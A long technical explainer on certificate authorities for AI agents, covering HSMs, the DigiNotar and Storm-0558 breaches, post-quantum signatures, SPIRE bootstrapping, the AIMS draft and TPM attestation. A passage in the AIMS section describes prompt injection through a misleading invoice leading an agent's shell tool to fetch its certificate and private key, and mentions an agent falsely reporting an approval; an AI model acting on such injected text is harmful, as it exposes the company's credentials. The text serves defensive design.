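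The private key never appears in this exchange, because two attributes protect it. If the key is "sensitive", no caller can read its value in plain form, and if it is not "extractable", no caller can export it through the standard interface, even in encrypted form. The HSM also records whether both settings have held since the key was created, and an auditor can check that record.

An HSM protects a key from copying, but it signs whatever an authorised caller submits, with little information about the contents. CA software often computes a certificate's digest itself and sends only that, so the HSM receives 48 bytes that could equally belong to a certificate for an invoice agent or for the gateway. Sending the whole certificate changes little, because an ordinary HSM treats it as a string of bytes and does not parse the name in it.

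### What FIPS 140-3 validation tests

Buyers usually judge an HSM by its validation under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic devices and software. An accredited laboratory tests the product, and a joint US and Canadian programme reviews the results and issues the certificate. The laboratory checks that the algorithms produce correct results, that the random number generator has a sound source of entropy, that the device tests itself at startup, and that it erases keys properly.

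Of the four levels, level 1 has no special requirements for physical protection. Level 2 requires the device to show traces of tampering and restrict operations by role. Level 3, the usual choice for a CA, requires the device to erase its secrets when someone opens it, identify each operator individually, and let private keys in or out only in protected form. Level 4 adds protection against attacks through abnormal voltage or temperature.

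A validation certificate covers specific hardware and firmware, run in approved mode. Installing a security update can therefore take an HSM outside its validation until the vendor has the new version tested, and an operator may have to choose between the patched firmware and the validated one. More importantly, the laboratory does not examine the server that sends requests to the HSM, so a level 3 device will put a valid signature on a forged gateway certificate if that server requests it.

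### Keys for the issuing CAs

An issuing CA cannot work like the root. The Agent Issuing CA signs about three times a second to renew all the invoice agents' certificates hourly, so three people with smart cards can't approve each signature. At most, they can unlock the key when the server starts and let the server use it unattended.

The server then needs its own credential, such as the HSM's PIN. *Solving the Bottom Turtle* (Feldman, Fox and colleagues, 2020), a book on SPIFFE, describes the resulting regress, in which protecting one secret creates another that needs protection. Someone who steals the PIN and can reach the HSM can sign with the key but still cannot copy it.

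The company has three common places to keep an issuing key.

| | Network HSM | Cloud key service | Software key |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder on the CA server can sign | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder on the CA server can copy the key | No | No | Yes |
| After the company shuts the intruder out | Forging stops | Forging stops | Forging continues elsewhere |
| Others the company must trust | HSM vendor | Cloud provider, and administrators of the cloud account | Anyone who can read the server's disk, memory or backups |
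| Record of signatures | HSM's log, if enabled | Provider's log, outside the server | The server's own log |
| Main cost | At least two devices and staff who can run them | A fee per key and signature, and no issuance during an outage | Almost none |

The first row is the same for all three. An HSM or a key service lets the company end an incident cleanly. For agents that already run in a public cloud, a key service is probably the best choice, because the company already depends on that provider and three signatures a second is a light load. A network HSM makes more sense for a company that has its own data centres or a rule against leaving keys at a provider.

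Keeping a CA key in software is less risky if the issuing CA is short-lived. By default, the server in SPIRE, the reference software that checks programs and issues SVIDs to them, creates its own CA key, gives the CA certificate a lifetime of 24 hours, and replaces both before the certificate expires. An attacker who copies the key once can use it for a day at most, but one who stays on the server can copy the next key too.

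A company can connect SPIRE to an existing hierarchy in two ways, and can use both together. With an upstream authority, the SPIRE server requests its CA certificate from another CA, such as AWS Private CA, Google's CA service or HashiCorp Vault, so the certificates it issues chain to the company's root. With a key manager for a cloud key service, the cloud service generates and stores the server's signing key, and the server sends each signing request to that service.

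An upstream authority changes the hierarchy in the running example. The offline root can't answer SPIRE's daily requests, so the company needs an online CA between the root and SPIRE:

```
Example Root CA            offline, path length 2
└── Agent Upstream CA      online, key in an HSM, path length 1
    └── SPIRE server CA    renewed daily, path length 0
        └── agent certificates
```

The original root had a path length of 1, which would make all these chains invalid. The company has to decide the path length before the ceremony, because it cannot edit the root certificate afterwards.

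### Misuse of keys in an HSM: DigiNotar

In 2011 an intruder obtained fraudulent certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch public CA that kept its keys in HSMs. Physical protection was not the weak point. Ryan Hurst, who consulted for the company in the 1990s, recalls that anti-tank barriers from the Second World War still stood around its data centre (*A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, Unmitigated Risk blog, May 2026).

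Fox-IT, the security company that investigated the breach for the Dutch government, reconstructed the attack in *Black Tulip* (2012). The intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June, worked through the internal network, and reached the servers that ran the CAs on 1 July. Those servers all belonged to one Windows domain, so one administrator's password gave access to them all. The intruder left behind a script for getting certificates signed, written in the CA software's own scripting language. The HSM required a smart card to activate a key, but the keys the intruder used were already active.

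The first fraudulent certificate dates from 10 July, and Fox-IT counted 531 in all. One covered all of Google's domains, and someone used it to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the fraudulent certificates it could find, but missed the Google one. The CA servers stored their own logs, which the intruder had altered, so the company could not list everything its keys had signed. Browser makers removed DigiNotar's roots, and the company went bankrupt in September.

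There is no sign that any key left an HSM. The devices worked as designed, but that did not protect anyone relying on a DigiNotar certificate.

### A stolen signing key: Storm-0558

In the other case, the attackers had the key itself. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group that Microsoft links to China, read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The group used a Microsoft key that signed login tokens for consumer accounts, which let it create tokens for any mailbox from its own computers.

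The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes an attack in which intruders used a Microsoft consumer signing key to get into mailboxes. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it years before the attack. But it replaced these keys by hand, and it stopped in 2021 after a replacement caused a major outage. Its services still accepted the key in 2023. Another flaw let a consumer key sign tokens for business and government mailboxes, much as a ledger server without the right rule would accept a gateway certificate from the Agent Issuing CA. The State Department discovered the intrusion from its own logs and told Microsoft.

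How the group got the key is still unknown. Microsoft first suggested that the key had been included in a memory dump from a crashed system, but later conceded that it had found no dump containing it. In September 2024 the company reported that it had begun generating and storing its token-signing keys in an HSM service and replacing them automatically. This is the right remedy for this failure because a key that can't leave its HSM can't end up in a crash dump, and regular replacement limits the value of any key that leaks anyway.

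### A CA in two attested parts

Hurst argues that CA keys are much more likely to be compromised over the network than physically stolen, and that CAs have put too much of their effort into buildings and audits. The proposal is to split the CA into two programs on separate machines:

1. The registration authority receives a certificate request, checks the requester's identity and applies the issuing policy. If the request passes, it signs an authorisation.
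2. The signing oracle receives the authorisation, repeats the checks it can make for itself, and asks the HSM to sign.

Each program runs in a protected environment whose hardware can attest which software it started. The programs check each other's attestation when they connect. The HSM signs only if the oracle's attestation matches a published version of its code, so an administrator who installs a modified oracle cannot use the key. For each certificate, the oracle also produces evidence of the code and policy used to approve it, and the issuance is recorded in a log that outside witnesses countersign. *A CA That Produces Evidence, Not Promises*, Hurst's follow-up post, reports that such a system was running in preproduction on AWS and Google Cloud.

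Hurst's design is meant to prevent attacks like the one on DigiNotar, where the intruder needed only an administrator's password and a script. Under this design, the script could not access the key because it would not match the published code, and the intruder could not rewrite the log undetected because outsiders would have countersigned it.

An attacker who takes over the registration authority (RA) but not the oracle is harder to stop. The oracle can reject a request that has the wrong format, repeats an earlier one or falls outside the permitted profile. But as of May 2026, it had no independent way to check an RA's report that an applicant controls `google.com`. Hurst concedes that "an RA compromise can still become a validation compromise". A public CA with this design could therefore still sign a fraudulent Google certificate, although the certificate would appear in the log.

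An internal CA is in a better position because the most important fact about an agent can come with its own proof. If the invoice agent's machine sends a hardware-signed TPM attestation, the oracle can verify it without relying on the registration authority. The oracle still relies on the registration authority for facts that lack such proof, such as that an employee has asked for a new agent.

The split adds little against a theft like Storm-0558's. An HSM already prevents a non-exportable key from being copied, whether one program or two send requests to the HSM. Hurst also allows a variant without that protection. In it, a key service checks the oracle's attestation and then releases the key into the oracle's memory, where a flaw in the protected environment could expose it. Certificates forged with a stolen key would lack the evidence and the log entry, but an ordinary gateway would still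 accept them because a TLS handshake checks neither.

Attestation also can't show that the policy is right. Hurst's system uses policies written in Cedar, a language whose evaluator skips any rule that refers to missing information. It would silently skip a rule such as "refuse if the device is flagged as stolen" for a device with no such field, and the attested code, running exactly as published, would issue the certificate. Hurst added a check that rejects such rules when developers build the program.

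The split seems worth adopting at the invoice company before the full design. The company can run the component that connects to the HSM on a dedicated machine, have it refuse any name that does not begin with `spiffe://example.internal/agent/`, and send its log to a system that the CA's administrators cannot edit. These steps need no attestation, and they would stop an intruder on the registration side from obtaining a gateway certificate.

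### An algorithm for ten to twenty years

A root created in December 2026 with a life of 10 to 20 years would expire between 2036 and 2046. That is after the last date on which the US government plans to allow RSA or elliptic curves. NIST's draft transition plan, published as IR 8547 in November 2024, covers both because a large quantum computer would break both:

| Signature keys | Deprecated after | Disallowed after |
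|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 and others of about the same strength | 2030 | 2035 |
| RSA-3072 and larger, P-256, P-384 | No earlier date | 2035 |

These dates bind federal agencies, not the invoice company, but HSM vendors and software library developers tend to follow them. Some companies plan to move sooner. According to Hurst, Google set a target in March 2026 to finish its migration by 2029.

Quantum computers are a less urgent threat to signatures than to encryption in one respect. An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a quantum computer exists, but a forged root signature is useful only while some component still trusts that root. The company therefore remains exposed to forgery until it has removed the old root from every component, even if it stopped signing with that root earlier.

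Progress in factoring on ordinary computers has mostly affected small RSA keys. NIST has not allowed new signatures with 1024-bit keys for over a decade, but some old internal systems still use them. Coding agents sped up two factoring records in September 2026. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) estimates that factoring a 1024-bit key would cost about $30 million in rented computing, and that RSA-2048 is out of reach by a factor of roughly 10¹¹.

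One of Google DeepMind's November 2026 findings directly concerns HSMs and builds on a way to forge a signature without factoring the key. The attacker sends the signing device about four billion chosen inputs and uses the responses to later compute a signature the device never made. That September, researchers had done this to a 1024-bit key in a real HSM, using 1,380 core-years of computing over five months. In a post listed under Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier notes that the method dates from 2007 and argues that it works only on signatures without padding, the fixed data that most systems add before signing.

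DeepMind's agents, working with human cryptographers, found that padding makes the forgery no harder once the caller controls at least 65 of the 128 bytes in the signed block (Antipov, 2026, *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*). PKCS#11 allows that much control when the caller supplies the data and the HSM only pads it. The agents also repeated the September forgery on a simulated device in just over three days, using 391 core-years of computation. Factoring the same key would take at least 500,000 core-years.

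The other finding is a way to share work when factoring many 1024-bit keys. The preparation takes about as much work as breaking one key, and each further key then takes about one-thirtieth of the work needed with earlier shared methods. Nobody has implemented the method yet, so these figures are only calculated.

Neither result threatens RSA-2048 in practice, and a company with any 1024-bit keys left should replace them. For larger RSA keys, the company can guard against the forgery by forbidding signing methods that let the caller compute the message digest, since Antipov notes that the attack does not apply if the HSM computes it. The company can also limit the signing rate. An HSM that makes 10,000 signatures a second could answer four billion requests in under five days, but at six a second, twice what the Agent Issuing CA needs, it would take about 21 years.

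Rumours of a much larger advance have circulated since late November. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had heard from several sources that OpenAI or Anthropic may have found a fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers. Aaronson could not confirm it. Six papers that Google published at the time contain no faster attack on RSA, though some people took them for the breakthrough. A fast factoring method would not by itself break elliptic curves, but Hurst suspects that the US agencies' December warning is about those. It would be unwise for the company to create a root now if it could not replace that root within a year or two.

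The main alternative is ML-DSA, a signature algorithm that NIST standardised in 2024 as FIPS 204 and that should resist quantum computers. The large HSM vendors Thales and Entrust added it to their firmware in 2025, and AWS added it to its key service the same year. Version 3.2 of PKCS#11 defines how to call it. A buyer should still check that the FIPS 140-3 certificate for the exact firmware version lists ML-DSA, because validation can lag behind a release by a year or more.

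ML-DSA's drawback is the size of its keys and signatures. At the middle strength, ML-DSA-65, a public key takes 1,952 bytes and a signature 3,309, compared with about 100 bytes each for P-384. In a mutual TLS handshake, each side sends an agent-level certificate, an issuing CA's certificate and a fresh signature. For both sides together, the keys and signatures alone total about 28 kilobytes, compared with one kilobyte for P-384. This makes little difference to an agent that keeps its connection to the gateway open, but it might slow one that reconnects for every call.

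Compatibility is the bigger obstacle, because a single library that can't verify ML-DSA can cut off a tool server. Hurst's system runs an elliptic-curve hierarchy and an ML-DSA-65 hierarchy side by side, with no shared keys. The invoice company could do the same, generating both roots in one ceremony. The P-384 root would serve every component now and expire by 2035. The ML-DSA root could last longer, and the company would move each component to it once that component's software supports ML-DSA. If the company wants only one root for now, P-384 with a life of five to eight years is the safer choice.

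Having two roots also guards against a possible weakness in ML-DSA, which is much younger than RSA. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, another signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was not yet in production use and rests on a different mathematical problem from ML-DSA, but both are based on lattices. A company that wants a backup root not based on lattices can use SLH-DSA, which NIST standardised at the same time as ML-DSA and whose security depends only on hash functions. Its signatures take at least 7,856 bytes, which is tolerable for a key that signs a few times a year.

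## How an agent or tool server gets its first certificate

The Agent Issuing CA should sign certificates only for genuine invoice agents, but a newly started agent has no credential to prove that it is one. Engineers call this the bootstrapping problem. If the company built a password into the agent's software, anyone who copied the password could obtain certificates too. Instead, the CA usually relies on whatever started the agent, such as an operating system or a cloud provider, which can describe the agent without the agent's help.

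### The certificate request

A component applies for a certificate by sending a certificate request. Nystrom and Kaliski (2000), in *PKCS #10*, describe the standard format, which works as follows:

1. The component generates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. It writes a request containing the public key, a name and any further attributes.
3. It signs the request with the private key.
4. The CA verifies the signature, establishes by other means who sent the request, and issues the certificate.

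The CA never receives the private key, but the signature on the request shows that the requester holds it. This stops an intruder from getting a certificate that combines the intruder's name with another component's public key. The signature does not show that the requester is entitled to the name. An intruder can generate a key pair, write `spiffe://example.internal/gateway` in the request and sign it correctly, so the CA has to decide the name itself. In normal operation, the SPIRE server uses only the public key from a request and takes the name from its own records.

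### One invoice agent, step by step

Suppose the 10,000 invoice agents run on 200 machines, 50 to a machine. Each agent runs in its own container, which packages a program with its files and separates it from other programs on the machine. Kubernetes, a widely used system, starts and stops the containers. The machines under one Kubernetes installation are called a cluster.

SPIRE consists of a server, which signs certificates, and a helper program on every machine. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* calls this helper an agent, but it doesn't involve a language model, so it is called the "SPIRE agent" below.

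An administrator first creates a registration entry on the server, which maps a set of properties to a name:

```
SPIFFE ID   spiffe://example.internal/agent/invoice
Parent ID   spiffe://example.internal/nodes/finance
Selectors   k8s:ns:finance
            k8s:sa:invoice-agent
            k8s:container-image:registry.example.internal/invoice@sha256:40c1...
```

The parent ID limits the entry to one set of machines. The selectors are the properties a program must have to receive the name. Here, the program must run in the `finance` namespace (a subdivision of the cluster) under the service account `invoice-agent` (an identity that Kubernetes assigns to programs), and its container image must have this digest.

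An invoice agent then gets its certificate in seven steps:

1. The SPIRE agent starts on a machine and connects to the server. It checks the server's certificate against a trust bundle that the company installed beforehand.
2. The SPIRE agent sends evidence of which machine it is on, in this case a token from Kubernetes. The server checks the token with the cluster and issues the SPIRE agent a certificate of its own.
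3. The SPIRE agent reconnects over mutual TLS and downloads the registration entries for its machine.
4. For each entry, it generates a key pair and sends the server a certificate request. It keeps the signed certificates ready.
5. The invoice agent starts and asks for its identity over a Unix socket, a channel that only programs on the same machine can use.
6. The SPIRE agent learns the caller's process number from the operating system. It uses that number to find the container, and asks the Kubernetes software on the machine for the container's namespace, service account and image.
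7. If these match every selector in an entry, the SPIRE agent returns the certificate chain, the private key and the trust bundle. If no entry matches, it refuses.

The invoice agent cannot ask for a particular certificate, because the request in step 5 has no parameters. SPIFFE also forbids the socket's operator from requiring a password or any other direct authentication, since a new program is not expected to have a secret, so all the evidence of the agent's identity has to come from the operating system and Kubernetes.

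The agent uses the trust bundle in step 1 to verify the server's identity. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* lists a setting, meant for testing, that skips this check. With that setting, an attacker on the network could impersonate the server and issue their own identities and trust bundles.

The SPIRE agent holds one key and certificate per entry, so all 50 invoice agents on a machine share the same ones. The server therefore signs only 200 certificates instead of 10,000, but the gateway cannot tell two invoice agents on the same machine apart, even by certificate serial number. To give each agent its own key, the company needs an entry for each copy. Kubernetes assigns every running copy a unique identifier that can serve as a selector, and a program that watches the cluster can write the entries as copies start.

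The private key also ends up in ordinary memory, because SPIFFE requires the reply in step 7 to contain it unencrypted. That rules out keys that never leave a TPM. SPIRE can use a TPM to identify the machine in step 2, but a company that wants to keep the invoice agent's own key in hardware needs a different way to request the agent's certificate.

Tool servers go through the same steps with their own entries.

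### Four ways to start

Step 2 is the first trust decision, and the company can choose what evidence to accept. The table includes ACME, a protocol that works without SPIRE.

| Method | Evidence | Whom the company must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Join token | A single-use string from the SPIRE server | Whoever delivers the string, and every system it passes through |
| Cloud instance document | A statement from the cloud provider about the machine | The provider, and anyone who can start or relabel machines in the company's account |
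| Kubernetes token | A token that the cluster issues to the SPIRE agent | The cluster's control software and its administrators |
| ACME | Control of a DNS name | Anyone who can change the DNS records or redirect traffic to the server |

A join token works on any Linux machine, but it proves only that the SPIRE agent received the token. If an intruder uses it first, the genuine machine's attempt fails, which at least warns the company. Someone or something has to deliver a new token to every new machine, which is acceptable for one gateway but awkward for a cluster that adds machines automatically.

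Cloud identity documents and Kubernetes tokens avoid the need to deliver a secret, because the platform already supplies them. A June 2026 draft on workload identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026) describes a wider shift from installing secrets to using such credentials. On Amazon's cloud, the SPIRE agent fetches a document that identifies its virtual machine, and the SPIRE server checks it through an Amazon interface. The server can also look up the machine's tags and use them as selectors, so permission to edit tags can become permission to obtain identities.

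Any program on an Amazon machine can normally fetch the same document, and an AI agent that can open web addresses might be tricked into doing so. SPIRE therefore accepts each Amazon machine only once. For the local socket, SPIFFE instead requires a fixed header in every request, which an attacker who controls only the address cannot add. On Microsoft's cloud, the equivalent token has a fairly wide scope by default, and SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE* recommends narrowing it to limit the damage if someone intercepts the token.

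With a Kubernetes token, the SPIRE server checks with the cluster that the token is genuine. The server doesn't have to run in that cluster, and one server can serve several. A Kubernetes token is the natural choice for the invoice agents because step 6 already depends on Kubernetes, but both checks then rely on the cluster. Feldman and colleagues note that several independent mechanisms give greater assurance. Evidence from the cloud provider or a TPM would make the machine check independent of the cluster, but it would not stop a cluster administrator from starting a false invoice agent on a genuine machine.

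Let's Encrypt issues certificates through the ACME protocol, which an internal CA can also offer. The CA sends the requester a random value, and the requester publishes proof based on that value, either on a web server at the requested name or in the name's DNS records. This suits a tool server with a fixed address, such as `mail.example.internal`, but not the invoice agents, which accept no connections and need a SPIFFE ID rather than a DNS name. An extension to ACME replaces the DNS proof with hardware attestation.

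### Who could obtain a false certificate

Using the company's root key takes three people with smart cards, but a single administrator can create a registration entry that assigns the name `/gateway` to any container. SPIRE agents check for new entries every five seconds by default, so the container would have a genuine gateway certificate almost at once. Keeping the server's key in an HSM would not prevent this.

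The people who can create entries may not be the ones the company regards as CA administrators. According to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, a common way to create entries on Kubernetes is to run a command inside the SPIRE server's container, so anyone whose Kubernetes permissions allow that can create them. SPIRE also has a command that signs a certificate for any chosen name without an entry, so a reviewer checking the list of entries would not see that certificate.

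Software can have the same power. Tekton is a system for building software on Kubernetes, and its instructions have users register its controller as an administrator on the SPIRE server so that the controller can create entries. A flaw in such a controller could let an attacker take any name in the trust domain.

Control of the cluster is nearly as valuable. The sample entry in SPIFFE's introductory guide uses only a namespace and a service account as selectors. If the invoice company did the same, anyone allowed to start containers in `finance` could run their own program under the account `invoice-agent` and receive the invoice agent's certificate. The image digest in the entry above prevents this substitution, but someone could still start the genuine image with a different command, such as a shell, because the digest covers the image and not the command the container runs.

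Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has demonstrated that an attacker with full control of a machine can get every identity that its SPIRE agent may issue. The SPIRE server limits the damage by giving each agent only the entries whose parent ID covers its machine, so the protection depends on how the administrator wrote those entries. If the gateway's entry named all 200 agent machines as its parent, a break-in on any of them would expose the gateway's identity. The gateway should run on its own machine, with an entry that names only that machine as its parent.

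An attacker who takes over the SPIRE server itself can sign for any name in its trust domain. Feldman and colleagues point out that SPIRE has no multi-party protection against this, and they recommend separate hardware for the server. The invoice company could also use a second SPIRE server for the gateway, as long as the ledger rejects gateway certificates from the first. The easiest way to protect the entries is to keep them in a version-controlled file, require a second person to approve each change, and raise an alarm when the server's list differs from the file.

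### Agents that share a process or container

SPIRE distinguishes processes and containers, but an AI agent often doesn't correspond to a single process or container. One process may run a planning agent, an agent that reads invoices and an agent that books them. All three have the same process ID, so they share one certificate, and the ledger cannot use it to check whether a booking came from the agent that was supposed to make it.

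Karthik Rampalli raised a similar problem at an IETF meeting in July 2026. Subagents often act with the credentials of the orchestrator, the agent that started them, so every request seems to come from the orchestrator. One participant asked how agents could share a credential that requires proof of possession of a private key. Agents running in a single process can share it because they can all use the key in memory. Aaron Parecki, who works on OAuth, suggested that existing OAuth methods could prevent some of this sharing. Rampalli proposes recording each delegation in a layer above the workload credential.

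The invoice company can avoid much of the problem by giving agents with different permissions separate containers and service accounts. This uses more memory and slows handoffs between agents, but it seems justified for the agent that books invoices. Two agents that only read the same mailbox can share a container and service account.

### AIMS: agents as workloads

SPIRE's procedure is the same whether or not a program uses a language model. Kasselman and colleagues think agents don't need a new procedure, and their draft combines existing standards into what they call an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). One of them argues in *Assembly Required*, an IDPro article for identity professionals, that the necessary standards exist but haven't been put together.

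AIMS is a conceptual model rather than a product, and a company can spread its functions over several systems. Six layers build on one another, starting with the identifier:

| Layer | What the draft asks for |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Exactly one per agent, which stays the same for the life of that identity; a SPIFFE ID qualifies |
| Credentials | A cryptographic link between the agent and its identifier, with an expiry time and preferably a short life |
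| Provisioning | Automatic issue and renewal while the agent runs, based on a check of the agent and its environment |
| Authentication | Mutual TLS, signed messages, or both |
| Authorisation | Usually OAuth tokens that record which agent is acting and for whom |
| Monitoring and remediation | Tamper-evident logs, and prompt reduction of access after a warning |

Policy and compliance apply to all six layers. Policy is their configuration, which a company may write in any format it can version and review. Compliance means comparing the logs with that policy. For the €4,200 booking, the log would have to record the agent's identifier, any user it was acting for, the ledger, the requested action, the decision and the time. It would also need an identifier that links related requests, and any risk information that affected the decision.

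The rule on user confirmation is stricter than the practice in many agent programs. If the invoice agent shows an accountant an "approve" button, clicking it does not count as authorisation. The agent has to get the authorisation server to turn the approval into a grant, for example through a notification on the accountant's phone. Otherwise a faulty or misled agent could report an approval that nobody gave.

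#### Provisioning

Provisioning has two phases, first issue and later renewals, and both depend on what AIMS calls posture assessment. The system gathers information about the agent, its software and the machine to decide whether to issue a credential. This information can also determine the name and the credential's type, attributes and lifetime. Steps 2 and 6 of the SPIRE procedure are one form of this assessment.

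The draft lists many kinds of evidence, from hardware attestation and software measurements to an operator's own assertion, but requires none of them. One kind may be enough where the risk is low, while higher-risk uses may need several independent kinds. This flexibility lets AIMS cover existing systems, but an auditor can infer little about how well a company checks its agents from its claim to follow AIMS. The auditor would have to ask what evidence the CA accepted for each name.

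AIMS also covers services that don't accept the agent's main credential. The agent can exchange that credential for one the service recognises. For example, the invoice company's outside mail provider might accept a token issued in exchange for the agent's certificate, and the company would then have one fewer password to store.

#### Credentials and the language model

The ban on giving the language model credentials also covers those that tools and services need. According to the draft, someone could otherwise use prompt injection to make the model disclose them. A program can comply by keeping keys out of the text it sends to the model and adding authentication after the model has chosen a tool.

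That is not enough for an agent that can run commands. Suppose the invoice agent has a shell tool that runs in its own container. A misleading invoice could cause the model to run a command that connects to the SPIRE socket. The command would run with the same image, namespace and service account as the invoice agent, so the SPIRE agent would return the certificate and the unencrypted private key. Both might then enter the model's context through the tool's output. To prevent this, the company can run such commands in a separate container without access to the socket, and make sure they cannot read the invoice agent's memory or files.

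#### Hardware keys

AIMS leaves hardware-held keys optional. This is reasonable for a common standard, because a peer verifies a signature the same way wherever the key is stored, and many agents run where no such hardware is available to them. However, the ledger cannot tell from an ordinary certificate whether the agent's key could have been copied. The draft allows credentials to carry attestation evidence as an additional attribute. A company that requires hardware keys for payments could use such an attribute or a separate issuing CA.

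#### Status and objections

The rules above come from version 03 of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, dated 6 July 2026. The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group has since adopted the draft and continued it as `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`, according to a record last updated on 9 September. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, but it does not make AIMS a standard, and the July version was meant only to be informational.

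Support at the July meeting was broad but not unanimous. The minutes record four people in favour, including two co-authors, Brian Campbell and Nick Steele. Another supporter wanted clearer definitions. One participant opposed adoption at that stage because the draft conflated definitions, and another asked whether it could separate agents from workloads. Later, a participant doubted that all agents are workloads, citing an agent that has only a client name and a secret.

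AIMS requires a unique identifier for every agent. `/agent/invoice` meets that requirement if the agent is the job, but not if each copy doing the job is a separate agent. SPIRE's ordinary checks cannot give separate identities to agents that share a process. The workload model fits the invoice company well because its agents are separate programs on machines the company controls. It fits less well where one program creates short-lived subagents with different permissions.

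### NIST's project and managed platforms

NIST's project on agent identity has not yet produced a procedure for issuing a first certificate. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence builds example systems with companies and publishes guides to them. In a February 2026 concept paper, the center proposed doing the same for agents, using existing identity standards. The paper asks how to issue an agent's keys, which is the bootstrapping problem, but does not choose among the methods above. A worked example from NIST would be useful mainly because AIMS leaves the choice of evidence open.

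A company that rents a managed agent platform leaves most of these decisions to the provider. In late 2025 Google introduced agent identities for Agent Engine, its service for hosting agents. Each agent gets a SPIFFE ID and an X.509 certificate that Google issues and manages. The customer doesn't run a SPIRE server or write registration entries, but has to trust Google to start the right software, assign the right name and protect the CA. An internal ledger server would also have to accept certificates from Google's CA for those agents.

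Other platforms may use signed tokens instead. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an August draft by an Anthropic employee, adapts AIMS to platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform gives every agent an identifier that it never reassigns, and signs a statement about the agent with a key specific to that customer. The agent exchanges the statement for an access token at the service it needs to use. The service sets up trust in the platform's issuer once and can then recognise new agents without registering each one.

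## How a TPM attests a machine and its keys

When the SPIRE server accepts a Kubernetes token, it depends on the cluster to describe the machine correctly. A TPM can supply evidence from the machine itself, which lets the company check that the machine contains a genuine TPM, that it booted known software, and that a particular private key is inside the TPM. Each check requires a different exchange with the chip, and most products perform only one or two of the checks.

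### The endorsement key and the attestation key

The manufacturer gives every TPM an endorsement key (EK) and usually signs a certificate for the key's public half. The EK normally stays the same for the life of the chip. The standard EK can decrypt but cannot sign, which protects privacy because anyone who collected signatures made by a permanent key could trace one computer across every service it contacted.

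Software on the machine has the TPM generate an attestation key (AK) for signing. A machine can have several AKs, and software can replace them at will. The TPM uses an AK to sign only statements that it composes itself, such as a report of its registers. An intruder who controls the machine's whole operating system therefore can't get an AK signature on invented register values, whereas an ordinary HSM signs whatever an authorised caller submits.

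A new AK has no certificate, so the SPIRE server can't distinguish it from a key that an attacker generated on a laptop. The Trusted Computing Group, which specifies TPMs, calls device identity "an often-overlooked part of the trust model" in its *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024). Evidence is of little use if a compromised machine can present a healthy machine's evidence as its own, so the server has to link the AK to a specific TPM.

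### Credential activation

The server makes this link by encrypting a secret that a TPM can recover only if it holds both keys. On one of the invoice company's 200 machines, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The SPIRE agent, the helper program on the machine, sends the server the EK certificate and a description of the AK, which consists of its public key and its attributes.
2. The server checks the EK certificate against the manufacturer's CA. It also checks that the attributes forbid moving the AK to another TPM and limit it to the TPM's own statements.
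3. The server hashes the AK's description to get the key's name, *N*. It picks a random secret *s* and a random seed *r*, and computes the values below.
4. The server sends c₁ and c₂ to the machine.
5. The TPM decrypts c₁ with the EK to get *r*, takes *N* from the AK it has loaded, derives *k* and recovers *s*.
6. The SPIRE agent returns *s*, and the server checks that it matches.

```
c₁ = Encrypt(EK, r)
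k  = KDF(r, N)
c₂ = Encrypt(k, s)
```

The function KDF derives an encryption key from its inputs, so a different name gives an unrelated key. Suppose an attacker copies the EK certificate of a company machine and sends it with an AK generated on a laptop. The laptop can't decrypt c₁. Forwarding the challenge to the company machine doesn't help, because its TPM has no key with the name *N* and therefore won't release *s*.

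A correct answer proves that the AK and the EK are in the same TPM, and the EK certificate shows who made that TPM. The exchange doesn't check whether the company owns the machine or what software the machine is running, so a machine full of malware would give the same answer. After the exchange, the server can accept statements signed by the AK without repeating it, including statements about the machine's software.

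### Measured boot

In a measured boot, each component starts the next one only after hashing it and giving the hash to the TPM. The firmware measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues note in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* that the TPM is passive and relies on another component to feed it the measurements. No earlier component can measure the code that runs first, so the company has to trust that code, which the Trusted Computing Group calls the root of trust for measurement.

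The TPM stores the hashes in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice to a boot register. It can only "extend" the register, an operation that SUSE describes as non-reversible. The TPM joins the new measurement to the register's old value and hashes the result:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ measurement)

The symbol ‖ means that one value follows the other. The boot registers return to their starting value only when the machine restarts. If a register starts at zero, then after three components with measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃ it contains

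H(H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂) ‖ m₃)

As a toy example, let every value have two digits, and let the hash function H be the remainder after division by 97. Suppose the measurements are 12 for the firmware, 45 for the bootloader and 78 for the kernel. The first step turns 0012 into 12. The second turns 1245 into 81, because 1245 = 12 × 97 + 81. The third turns 8178 into 30.

| Boot sequence | After first | After second | After third |
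|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware 12, bootloader 45, kernel 78 | 12 | 81 | 30 |
| Same, but with an altered bootloader, 46 | 12 | 82 | 33 |
| Original components, with kernel before bootloader | 12 | 17 | 96 |

Changing one component, or the order of two, changes the final value. An altered bootloader can record a false measurement of the kernel it starts, but the firmware has already recorded a measurement of the bootloader, and that measurement can't be removed until the machine restarts.

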